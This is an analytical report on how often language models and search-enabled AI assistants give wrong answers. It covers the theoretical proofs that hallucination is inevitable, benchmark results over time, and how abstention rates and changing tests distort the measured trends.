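Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to have proved that no language model can be free of hallucinations. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List all the language models in some class, in every state of training, and list all possible questions.
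2. Look up the first model's answer to the first question and define the correct answer as something else. Do the same for the second model and the second question, and so on.
3. Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question.

In a stronger version of the argument, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the argument and adds that a second model cannot fix the problem by checking the first, because the theorem applies to the second model too.

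The mathematics is correct, but the proof constructs its "truth" to contradict the models, whereas a real fact such as Kalai's birthday does not depend on what DeepSeek-V3 answers. The theorem shows that no model can be right about everything in every possible world, which is much weaker than showing that every model must often be wrong about the actual world.

Xu and colleagues also give examples of tasks too large for any practical model, such as listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. For *n* = 40, there are more than a trillion strings, but a model could respond that the list is too long. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model does not hallucinate if it never answers, and that their main theorem does not apply to models that get information from outside sources such as databases.

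Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that a model can fail on infinitely many questions and still get only a tiny share of the questions people ask wrong. Suppose half of the questions people ask are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three, and so on. A model that gets every question longer than 20 words wrong fails on infinitely many possible questions, but on only about one in a million of those people ask.

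Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough correct training data, some method can make the probability of a hallucination as small as anyone wants, whatever the truth is. The diagonal argument therefore sets no floor above zero for the error rate. The method in the proof memorises questions and answers and returns a blank for any question it has not seen. The data it needs grow exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10<sup>28</sup> possible texts of 20 characters. So the proof does not show that a practical model can get close to zero errors, and Suzuki and colleagues do not claim that it does.

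The 2025 paper replies more simply that a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator could answer the questions these cover and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would be far less useful than a chatbot. The two sides disagree mostly about whether a system that often declines to answer still counts as a solution, and hardly at all about the mathematics.

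### Errors that need different remedies

More knowledge removes errors about facts that are missing from the training text, and about some that are in it. References to books and articles usually appear in several places, so few of them should occur only once in the training text, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. Better methods help with other errors. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because models process text in chunks such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before answering, spelled the word out and found one.

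Some questions have answers that no one could find, such as the birthday of a person for whom no record exists. A realistic mix of questions will include some of these, so a model's accuracy will stay below 100%. Its error rate can still reach zero if it declines to answer them.

Abstaining when uncertain does little to prevent errors that a model learned from false sources. If several newspaper articles in the training data say that the coati is also called the "Brazilian aardvark", nothing obvious marks the claim as false. Removing these errors requires better sources or specific correction, and later training has already reduced the number of common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that models repeat.

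Ambiguous questions cause another kind of error. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be true without telling them what they wanted to know. The model could ask what the person meant, but most tests would give it no credit for asking.

### What this means for a forecast

A model's error rate on closed-book questions is the share of questions it answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are wrong. GPT-5-mini normally answered 36.8% of the questions and got 56.5% of those wrong, for an error rate of 20.8%. When told to guess, it answered 98.5% and got 77.9% of those wrong, for an error rate of 76.7%. Its developer can move the rate between these levels by changing how readily the model answers.

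The normal error rate fell from 76.8% for o4-mini to 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, almost entirely because GPT-5-mini abstained more often. The two models' knowledge was nearly the same, since they got 20.2% and 21.8% of the questions right when they had to guess. A forecaster who expected the same proportional drop again would predict 5.6% for the next model. But GPT-5-mini already abstained on 63% of the questions, and a similar drop through more abstention alone would leave very few answered. The rate could also jump back up if users complained about unanswered questions and the developer made the next model less cautious.

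The error rate can therefore have a floor above zero only if the model must answer a given share of questions. That floor depends on how many questions the model can answer correctly and how well it can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. A forecast error rate of 5% means something very different for a model that answers 95% of questions than for one that answers 30%.

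## Language models' error rates on questions answered without search

No single test covers language models' error rates without search from 2021 to late 2026. TruthfulQA, from 2021, asks about common misconceptions. SimpleQA, from 2024, asks short questions with one clear answer, and AA-Omniscience, from 2025, asks specialist questions in fields such as law and medicine. All three use questions chosen to be hard for the models of the day, so the error rates are well above what most users would see. Joining the three sets of results into one curve would be misleading, but changes within one test can show whether models have improved.

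### TruthfulQA and the effect of size

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models on 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model tested gave untruthful answers to 42% of the questions, compared with 6% for people.

The largest models were generally the least truthful. A bigger model imitates its training text more closely, and that text contains common misconceptions. A forecaster who extrapolated from model size in 2021 would have expected these errors to increase, but the trend depended on a training method that later changed. Lin and colleagues thought that making models bigger was less promising than training them further with a goal other than imitating web text. Developers soon did train models further, and models now repeat these misconceptions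 less often.

TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model that gave only that reply would score 100% for truthfulness. The test measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods and is a poor measure of how many facts it knows.

### SimpleQA

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, designed SimpleQA so that each question has a single, indisputable answer. They collected the questions adversarially, looking for ones that GPT-4 got wrong. *HalluLens* (2025) describes the test as a replacement for older quizzes such as TriviaQA, on which models had become too good to tell apart. SimpleQA's 4,326 questions give a margin of sampling error of at most 1.5 percentage points.

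OpenAI has published these results for its own models, all without web search:

| Model | Released | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 63% | 37% | under 1% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 49% | 51% | under 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking | August 2025 | 55% | 40% | 5% |

The share of wrong answers fell by a third in 15 months, but not steadily. The fourth reading, 51%, would have been hard to predict from the first three. Much of this unevenness is probably due to the models belonging to different product lines. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model, and large models tend to store more facts, while OpenAI built o1 and o3 to reason through problems step by step. Sorting the models by release date therefore mixes changes in size with changes in reasoning.

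OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong. That is low for the field. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that between 2% and 42% of the questions in widely used tests are invalid. In 2025 Google published a revised version, SimpleQA Verified, with 1,000 questions it had checked and filtered. By Google's own measurements, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 54.5% of these right and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, got 72.1%, a large gain on the same test. These scores are not comparable with the 63% that GPT-4.5 got on the original questions.

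### More right answers and more wrong ones

The best-known reversal came in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. The system card for the two models included PersonQA, a set of questions on public facts about people. OpenAI's "hallucination rate" on this test is the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly. The last column divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

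| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, out of all questions not answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

The newer o3 tried to answer 92% of the questions, while o1 tried only 63%. Compared with o1, o3's share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher, or twice as high. Much of the press coverage treated this doubling as a sign that hallucination was getting worse. OpenAI attributed it to o3 making more claims overall, which leads to more right claims as well as more wrong ones.

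Despite answering more questions, o3 and o4-mini still scored lower than o1 when wrong answers were subtracted from right ones. o1 scored 31, o3 scored 26 and o4-mini scored −12. o4-mini, a much smaller model, did have less knowledge than o1, since it got fewer questions right while attempting more.

The two ways of counting wrong answers also rank the newer models differently. Wrong answers made up a clearly larger share of all questions for o4-mini than for o3, but a slightly smaller share of the questions each model failed to get right. This is because o4-mini answered fewer questions correctly, which left more on which it could decline to answer.

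### Three error rates for one model

AA-Omniscience also divides wrong answers by all the questions that a model failed to get right. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the test, and *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from business and law to software engineering. An automated program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, removed ambiguous ones, and tried them on models from many companies to make sure they were difficult. One question asks how much heat a short ton of coal coke gives off when it burns, in million Btu. The correct answer is 24.8, and a grading model marks "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong.

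Before each question, the model reads an instruction to answer only if it is confident, since no answer is better than a wrong one. Models that guess on this test are therefore guessing against instructions. The hallucination rate is

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

Right answers do not appear in the formula at all. Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, got 46.9% of the questions right and 26.5% wrong, and abstained on 26.6%. Three different error rates follow from these numbers:

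| Denominator | Calculation | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 26.5 / 100 | 26.5% |
| Questions the model answered | 26.5 / 73.4 | 36.1% |
| Questions the model did not get right | 26.5 / 53.1 | 49.9% |

Someone about to ask a question of this difficulty has a 26.5% chance of getting a wrong answer. Once the model has given an answer, the chance that it is wrong is 36.1%. The hallucination rate of 49.9% is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. That rate is useful to a developer, but it does not mean that half of the model's statements are false.

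### Why the most accurate model can have a high hallucination rate

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 20/60, or 33%. The model then improves, correctly answering 35 of the questions it had skipped and 5 of those it had got wrong. With 80 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 5 abstentions, its hallucination rate is now 15/20, or 75%. The model makes fewer errors, but its rate has more than doubled because the denominator, which counts only wrong answers and abstentions, has fallen from 60 to 20.

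According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in late 2026, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model gets about 12% of the questions wrong. The remaining 9% are abstentions and partly correct answers. The hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get fully right, is therefore about 57%.

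Gemini 4 Carbon has a far lower rate. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that 4.2% is the lowest rate among models that get at least 45% of the questions right. If Carbon gets at least 45% right, it answers 4.2% of the remaining questions wrong, which is at most 2.3% of all questions. It may leave more than half of the questions unanswered.

Whether Fable or Carbon is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Carbon gets exactly 45% right, Fable gives 34 more right answers per 100 questions and about 10 more wrong ones. Fable is then the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about three and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. The harm may well exceed that level for legal citations, but it would not for a pub quiz. If Carbon gets more than 45% right, the break-even point is lower.

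A model with very little factual knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate. At one point in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%.

The same confusion can affect arguments about model size. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) argues against ever larger models by citing hallucination rates of 94% for the large model DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for the smaller GLM-5.2. But these rates don't measure how many questions either model got right. The post's figures also support its argument poorly, since it gives a rate of 48% for Claude Fable 5, which it describes as one of the biggest models in the world.

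### Eight months on the same questions

The original 6,000 questions stayed in use from November 2025 until October 2026, long enough to compare several generations of models. The results for the first three models in the table come from Jackson and colleagues, and those for Gemini 3 Pro come from VentureBeat. The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The accuracy of GPT-5.5 comes from a later version of the same leaderboard, and its hallucination rate comes from arrowtsx.dev. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the published scores, so it may be off by about a percentage point.

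| Model | Released | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | August 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | October 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 54% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 55% | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% |

OpenAI's models improved over these eight months. GPT-5.5 answered 18 percentage points more of the questions correctly than GPT-5 and about 12 points fewer incorrectly, but its hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%. A forecaster who followed only that rate would have concluded that OpenAI's models were becoming less reliable, even though GPT-5.5 gave a quarter fewer wrong answers to these questions.

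Google's progress came instead from better judgment about when to abstain, at least on questions like these. Gemini 3.1 Pro got almost the same number of questions right as Gemini 3 Pro, but the share it got wrong fell from 40% to 22% in three months. The improvement is just as real for users, but, as with GPT-5-mini, abstaining more can reduce errors only so far.

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate in the table and the fewest right answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 both gave more wrong answers than right ones, as did all but three models when the test launched.

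Artificial Analysis kept the same questions but changed how it grades the answers. Its methodology page lists a new grading model from January 2026 and another from August. When Gemini 3 Pro came out, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put its accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's 39%, or at about 53%. A later leaderboard gives the same model 56%. Because the questions didn't change, a more lenient or more accurate grader is a plausible reason. The shift of about three points is too small to explain OpenAI's 18-point gain, but it is larger than the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. When it changed the grader in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores on its overall index rose slightly because the grading had become more robust.

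### How a new version breaks the series

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out "saturated" questions that most models now got right. Artificial Analysis compares each model's net score on the two versions and warns that most models score lower on the new one because the questions changed, not because the models got worse.

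The results for Claude Sonnet 5 show how this happens. On 6,000 questions, its percentages correspond to 2,814 right answers, 1,590 wrong ones and 1,596 abstentions. Suppose someone deletes 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly and changes nothing else:

| | 6,000 questions | 5,000 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 46.9% | 36.3% |
| Wrong | 26.5% | 31.8% |
| Net score | 20.4 | 4.5 |
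| Hallucination rate | 49.9% | 49.9% |

The model's answers are exactly the same, but it seems to have lost a fifth of its knowledge and most of its net score. The hallucination rate does not change, because the formula leaves out right answers. This is an advantage of that measure, but the protection is incomplete, since a particular model will sometimes get wrong a question that most models get right.

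The highest accuracy rose from 57% on the old version to 79% on the new one. The new version lacks the easiest questions, so the true gain was probably larger than 22 points. Harder texts had similarly hidden progress in machine translation. Measuring the true gain would require comparing GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 on the same version.

Scores may also be high because developers have trained their models on the questions, some of which are public. When version 1.1 came out, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. On average, the models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so memorising those questions did not produce the gains.

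Vectara, a software company, changed its test more sharply. The test ranks models by hallucination rate, the share of their document summaries that contain something the document does not support, as judged by another program. The models are given the documents, so these are not closed-book errors. In November 2025 the company replaced its roughly 1,000 mostly short documents with more than 7,700, many of them much longer, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance.

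| Model | Old documents | New documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 5.6% |

Neither model had changed, but the measured error rate for GPT-4o was more than six times as high, and the two models' ranking reversed. Multiplying every old score by the same number would therefore not have made the old scores comparable with the new ones. The low rates of early 2025 were correct for short news stories, but people who quoted them as general error rates for summaries were extrapolating to documents that nobody had tested.

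### Easy questions, many times

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience consist mostly of questions that few people could answer. *Humanity's First Exam* instead uses tasks that most people can do, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% when a task counted only if they got it right on all sixteen tries.

Kelly and colleagues tested successive models on the same questions at about the same time, so the recent progress in their results is not due to a change of test.

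| Model | Wrong on a single try | Tasks with at least one error in sixteen tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.3% | 50.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 26.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 7.6% |

Both measures fell for both companies. For OpenAI's model, the error rate on single tries fell by less than a third, while the share of tasks with any error fell by more than half. At least one model from the first seven months of 2026 had failed each question, which makes those earlier models look worse than they are. This does not distort the comparison between the four models in the table, because they all came out after the questions were collected.

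Very little of this exam concerns facts. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes about what was in a picture, most often about a position or a count. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, the share of mathematical and rule-following tasks it always got right rose from 55% to 97.5%, but the share of vision tasks rose only from 67% to 70%.

About 8% of the wrong answers are closer to hallucination. In these, the model gave the standard solution to a famous riddle that the researchers had altered, or accepted a false premise. People also accepted false premises. When the researchers asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

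### More knowledge or more caution

If both models took the same test, the change in right answers helps show whether errors fell because of more knowledge or more abstention. In this table, "neither" covers abstentions and partly correct answers, and all changes are in percentage points.

| Test | Older and newer model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o, gpt-5-thinking | +17 | −21 | +4 |
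| SimpleQA | o4-mini, GPT-5-mini | −5 | −56 | +61 |
| PersonQA | o1, o3 | +12 | +17 | −29 |
| AA-Omniscience | GPT-5, GPT-5.5 | +18 | −12 | −6 |
| AA-Omniscience | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1 | −18 | +17 |

The two largest OpenAI comparisons, in the first and fourth rows, show a gain in knowledge. In the fourth, the newer model made fewer errors even though it abstained less. By contrast, the small models' 56-point drop in errors came entirely from more abstention, as did nearly all of Google's improvement between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The rise in errors from o1 to o3 came mostly from a fall in abstention, which hid a gain in knowledge.

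The share of right answers has risen in every comparison between large models. On AA-Omniscience, the highest share rose from 39% to 57% on the same set of questions. This is the most dependable trend in these tests, but it covers less than a year, and the models with the most right answers have not had the fewest wrong answers.

The share of wrong answers has a weaker trend because it also depends on how readily a model answers, and it rose between o1 and o3. The hallucination rate has no clear trend among the most accurate models. It was 81% for GPT-5, 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5 and, on different questions, about 57% for Claude Fable 5.2. A forecaster would do better to predict the shares of right answers and abstentions separately and calculate the share of wrong answers from them.

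## Error rates of AI assistants that search the web

Most popular AI assistants can now search the web for facts they never learned in training. Searching removes many of the errors seen in closed-book tests, but it also adds new ones. An assistant can find the wrong page, misread the right one, or cite a page that does not contain the claim.

### From question to citation

An assistant that searches the web answers in roughly five steps, each with its own kind of error. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, collected examples in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study it ran with the BBC on how assistants answer news questions.

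1. The assistant decides whether to search and writes one or more queries. If it does not search, its answer may be out of date. In late May 2025 Gemini answered, without citing any page, that Francis was still pope, although he had died in April.
2. A search engine returns pages, which may be old or beside the point. Copilot's answer that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford came from a BBC article from 2006.
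3. The assistant chooses which pages to rely on. Perplexity drew part of an answer about Tesla from a satirical column and gave no sign that it was satire.
4. The assistant writes the answer and may misstate what the pages say. Gemini answered that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited describes the tariffs as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.
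5. The assistant attaches links to its statements. ChatGPT's sources on the pope included the Wikipedia article about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster.

Searching helps most with facts that were rare in the training text or have changed since. For the *New York Times*, the AI company Oumi entered SimpleQA questions into Google and graded the AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that summaries written by Gemini 3 answered 91% of 1,609 questions correctly. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro got 72% right on Google's revised version of the test. Gemini models score about the same on both versions, so most of the difference probably comes from searching. Some may come from the selection of questions, because Oumi could only use those for which Google showed a summary with readable sources.

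Searching helps less when few reliable pages exist. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, cites research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the rest. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it had written about the claims.

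### The BBC and EBU studies

*Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (Elliott, 2025) describes the BBC's first test, run in December 2024. The BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. Its journalists found significant problems in 51% of 362 answers.

For the larger study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of these assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They counted an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

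| Type of problem | Answers with a significant problem |
| --- | --- |
| Any | 45% |
| Sources missing, wrong or not supporting the claim | 31% |
| Inaccurate facts or quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

The 45% includes answers with bad sources as well as answers with wrong facts, and bad sources were more common, although the BBC has since cited the figure as the share of answers with "at least one significant error". Gemini also raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants together. All four had similar rates of factual error, from 18% to 22%.

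Failure rates can be much higher when they include problems other than factual errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error.

Only the BBC took part in both rounds, so the EBU report measures progress from the BBC's answers alone:

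| | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers rated | 362 | 237 |
| Any significant problem | 51% | 37% |
| Inaccuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion not distinguished from fact | 12% | 3% |

If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 8 points for the change in the first percentage row and 7 points for the change in inaccuracy. The overall improvement is probably real, but the drop in inaccuracy could be due to chance. The true margins are wider, because four assistants answered each question and a hard question could lead all of them to make errors.

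The conditions also changed between rounds. The BBC used paid versions of three assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which should have made the second round's results look worse. But the broadcasters had to agree on most of the second round's questions well in advance, so probably fewer of them were about breaking news, which assistants handle badly.

The BBC repeated its first study within months, as it had promised. Neither organisation appears to have published another round in 2026, so the trend is based on two measurements about six months apart.

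### Were the questions too hard?

The EBU responds to this objection that it did not try to force mistakes. It chose questions that audiences often searched for and that most of the broadcasters had covered, without considering difficulty. Difficulty still strongly affected the results. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different mix of equally popular questions could have given a very different average.

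The wording of the prompts is a more serious weakness. Few people begin a question with "Use BBC News sources where possible", and the instruction may have caused some false attributions to the broadcasters. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they compete with the assistants for readers and some are in legal disputes with AI companies. The study also lacks a human baseline, because the journalists did not rate ordinary news articles by the same rules. The EBU acknowledges that news organisations make similar errors but argues that they have procedures for correcting them.

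For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, including questions about voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. The recurring errors were outdated figures, rules for one part of the UK presented as UK-wide, and answers that changed from day to day. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year, so this newer project may eventually give a better trend.

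### NewsGuard and the end of refusals

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has tested chatbots on false claims since 2024. It wrote three prompts for each of ten false claims: a neutral one, one that assumed the claim was true, and one meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). A response could repeat the claim, debunk it, or do neither.

| Month | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked it |
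| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the first and last rows. False answers nearly doubled, but debunks also rose, by 14 points, because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer.

In August 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts, and 26% of those answers were false, so 18% of all prompts got a false answer. If the chatbots had answered every prompt with the same accuracy, that share would have risen to 26%. The other 9 points of the rise, to 35%, came from a higher error rate among the answers.

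NewsGuard blames web search for leading the chatbots to unreliable pages, some of them planted by propagandists. According to The Decoder, some chatbots in the audit confused old newspapers with Russian propaganda sites that had similar names. But the error rate among answers would also rise if the chatbots had previously declined the hardest prompts and now answered them. The published totals are not enough to separate the two causes.

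Whether chatbots got worse also depends on how one counts refusals. NewsGuard's monthly reports, such as *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), define the "fail rate" as false answers plus non-responses. By that definition the rate fell from 49% to 35% over the year, although NewsGuard's press release announced that the average fail rate had doubled. The doubling matters more for users who would otherwise have found the truth elsewhere, since a refusal does them little harm, but users who would have believed the claim benefit more from a debunk than from a refusal.

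The results also vary too much from month to month for a comparison of two months to show a trend. The rate of false answers rose by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025, nearly as much as in the whole preceding year. Each month's test uses only ten claims, all new, so one or two unusually convincing ones can move the average. The EBU study also found that refusals declined, from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5%, while the answers the BBC evaluated became somewhat better. Fewer refusals therefore do not necessarily mean a worse record on ordinary news questions.

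NewsGuard's later study, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), tested only pro-China claims, so its results do not continue the earlier series. Ten Western chatbots failed to debunk the claims 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer.

### Chatbots and search results on the same questions

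NewsGuard's prompts are unlike most of what people ask, so a figure of 35% is weak evidence about ordinary use. Asking a search engine the same questions at least shows whether it does better. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes such a test from July 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, with one neutral and one leading question for each. The testers asked six chatbots and four search engines these questions.

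The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge them at all in 12 of 180 responses (7%), according to Abu-Fadel, and gave mixed answers in the rest. The first page of search results failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%), even under a lenient standard that passed a page if at least one relevant result did not repeat the falsehood. The test used only 15 stories, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. The generated summaries above the search results did worse than the ordinary links, mostly because of Bing.

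Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed responses still gave useful context and links. The rarity of the questions is a good reason not to treat 7% as a general error rate, but it does not undermine the comparison, because both technologies faced the same questions. As for the added context, Wack told NPR that a caveat is better than none but may come too late. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point* and only mentioned in the sixth paragraph of its response that it could not find official confirmation.

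Publishing such a test also makes it harder to repeat. Google said it had already updated some of the responses, and Bing stopped showing summaries for the failed questions that NPR had sent to Microsoft. Asking the same questions again could therefore produce a lower error rate even if the systems had not improved on anything else.

### Google's generated summaries

More than two billion people see Google's AI Overviews. Three audits in 2026 checked whether the cited pages support what the summaries state, and their results differ by a factor of four. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used trending searches, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used health questions.

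| Audit | Questions | What counted as the source | Unsupported claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of every page the summary cites | 11% |
| Webb | SimpleQA | Only the passages that the links point to | 33% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | The pages cited for that statement | About 43% |

Part of the difference comes from the method, because eight full pages are more likely to contain support for a claim than a few highlighted passages. The questions also contribute, since more than half of the summaries in the trending-search audit were about sport or entertainment, while the health questions averaged 44 words. Agnoli and colleagues also left out of their 43% the statements without any citation, which made up another 20.8% of all statements.

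An unsupported claim can still be true. In the trending searches, the sources contradicted the claim or each other for 4.1% of claims and did not mention the claim for 7.0%. Among the health summaries, accuracy was unrelated to how well the citations supported the statements.

A language model graded the health summaries against doctors' lists of what a good answer should contain or avoid. The summaries earned 54% of the points for accuracy and only 22% for completeness. Where a list named a specific false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22% of the summaries contained it. That rate covers only risks the doctors had listed, so it isn't the share of all health summaries that are harmful.

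Only Oumi's test has measurements from two dates. On the 158 questions Oumi could assess both times, wrong answers fell from 11% in late 2025 to 6% in early 2026, after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The share of summaries that were right and fully supported by their sources also fell, from 52% to 38%. With so few questions, the drop in wrong answers could be chance, but chance less easily explains the decline in support. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble real searches. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on Google's corrected version. This addresses the objection about errors but not the one about real searches.

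### ChatGPT's ordinary traffic

OpenAI tested its models with browsing switched on, using typical ChatGPT conversations rather than unusual questions, and the GPT-5 models made fewer wrong claims than their predecessors. A model could achieve this by saying less, so OpenAI also counted correct claims. OpenAI's o3 averaged 7.7 correct claims per answer, and gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2. Together with the error rates, these counts imply that wrong claims fell from about 1.1 per answer to 0.3, so shorter answers explain very little of the improvement. Among the faster models, GPT-4o made about 1.0 wrong claims and 6.8 correct ones per answer, while gpt-5-main made about 0.6 and 5.9.

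The grading program's verdicts matched people's on only 75% of claims, so a 4.5% error rate is uncertain. The ranking of the models is more reliable because the same program graded them all, unless it is biased toward the newer models' style.

Later figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Aigazine, citing a later OpenAI document, reports that GPT-5 Thinking made errors in 1.1% of claims, compared with 4.5% in the earlier figures, and major errors in 7.3% of answers, compared with 4.8%. Because the two rates for the same model moved sharply in opposite directions, OpenAI must have changed the conversations, the grader or the definitions. In the later set, GPT-5.1 made errors in 1.5% of claims, slightly more than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 made errors in 0.8%.

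### Less checking and harder questions

A lower error rate may not reduce harm, because people may check less. Suppose that checking an answer takes one minute and always reveals an error, while an undetected error wastes 20 minutes of the user's time. Checking then saves time on average only if the error rate is above 5%. A sensible user would check every answer at an error rate of 6% and never be misled, but would stop checking at 4% and be misled by one answer in 25. The user's average time lost per question would still fall, from 1 minute to 0.8 minutes. But anyone else who depends on the answers, such as a patient or a reader, would now receive errors that the user previously caught.

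People may also begin to ask harder questions. Suppose an assistant gets 4% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones wrong. If 10% of questions are hard, the overall error rate is 5.6%. If both rates halve but the share of hard questions grows to 45%, the overall rate is still 5.6%.

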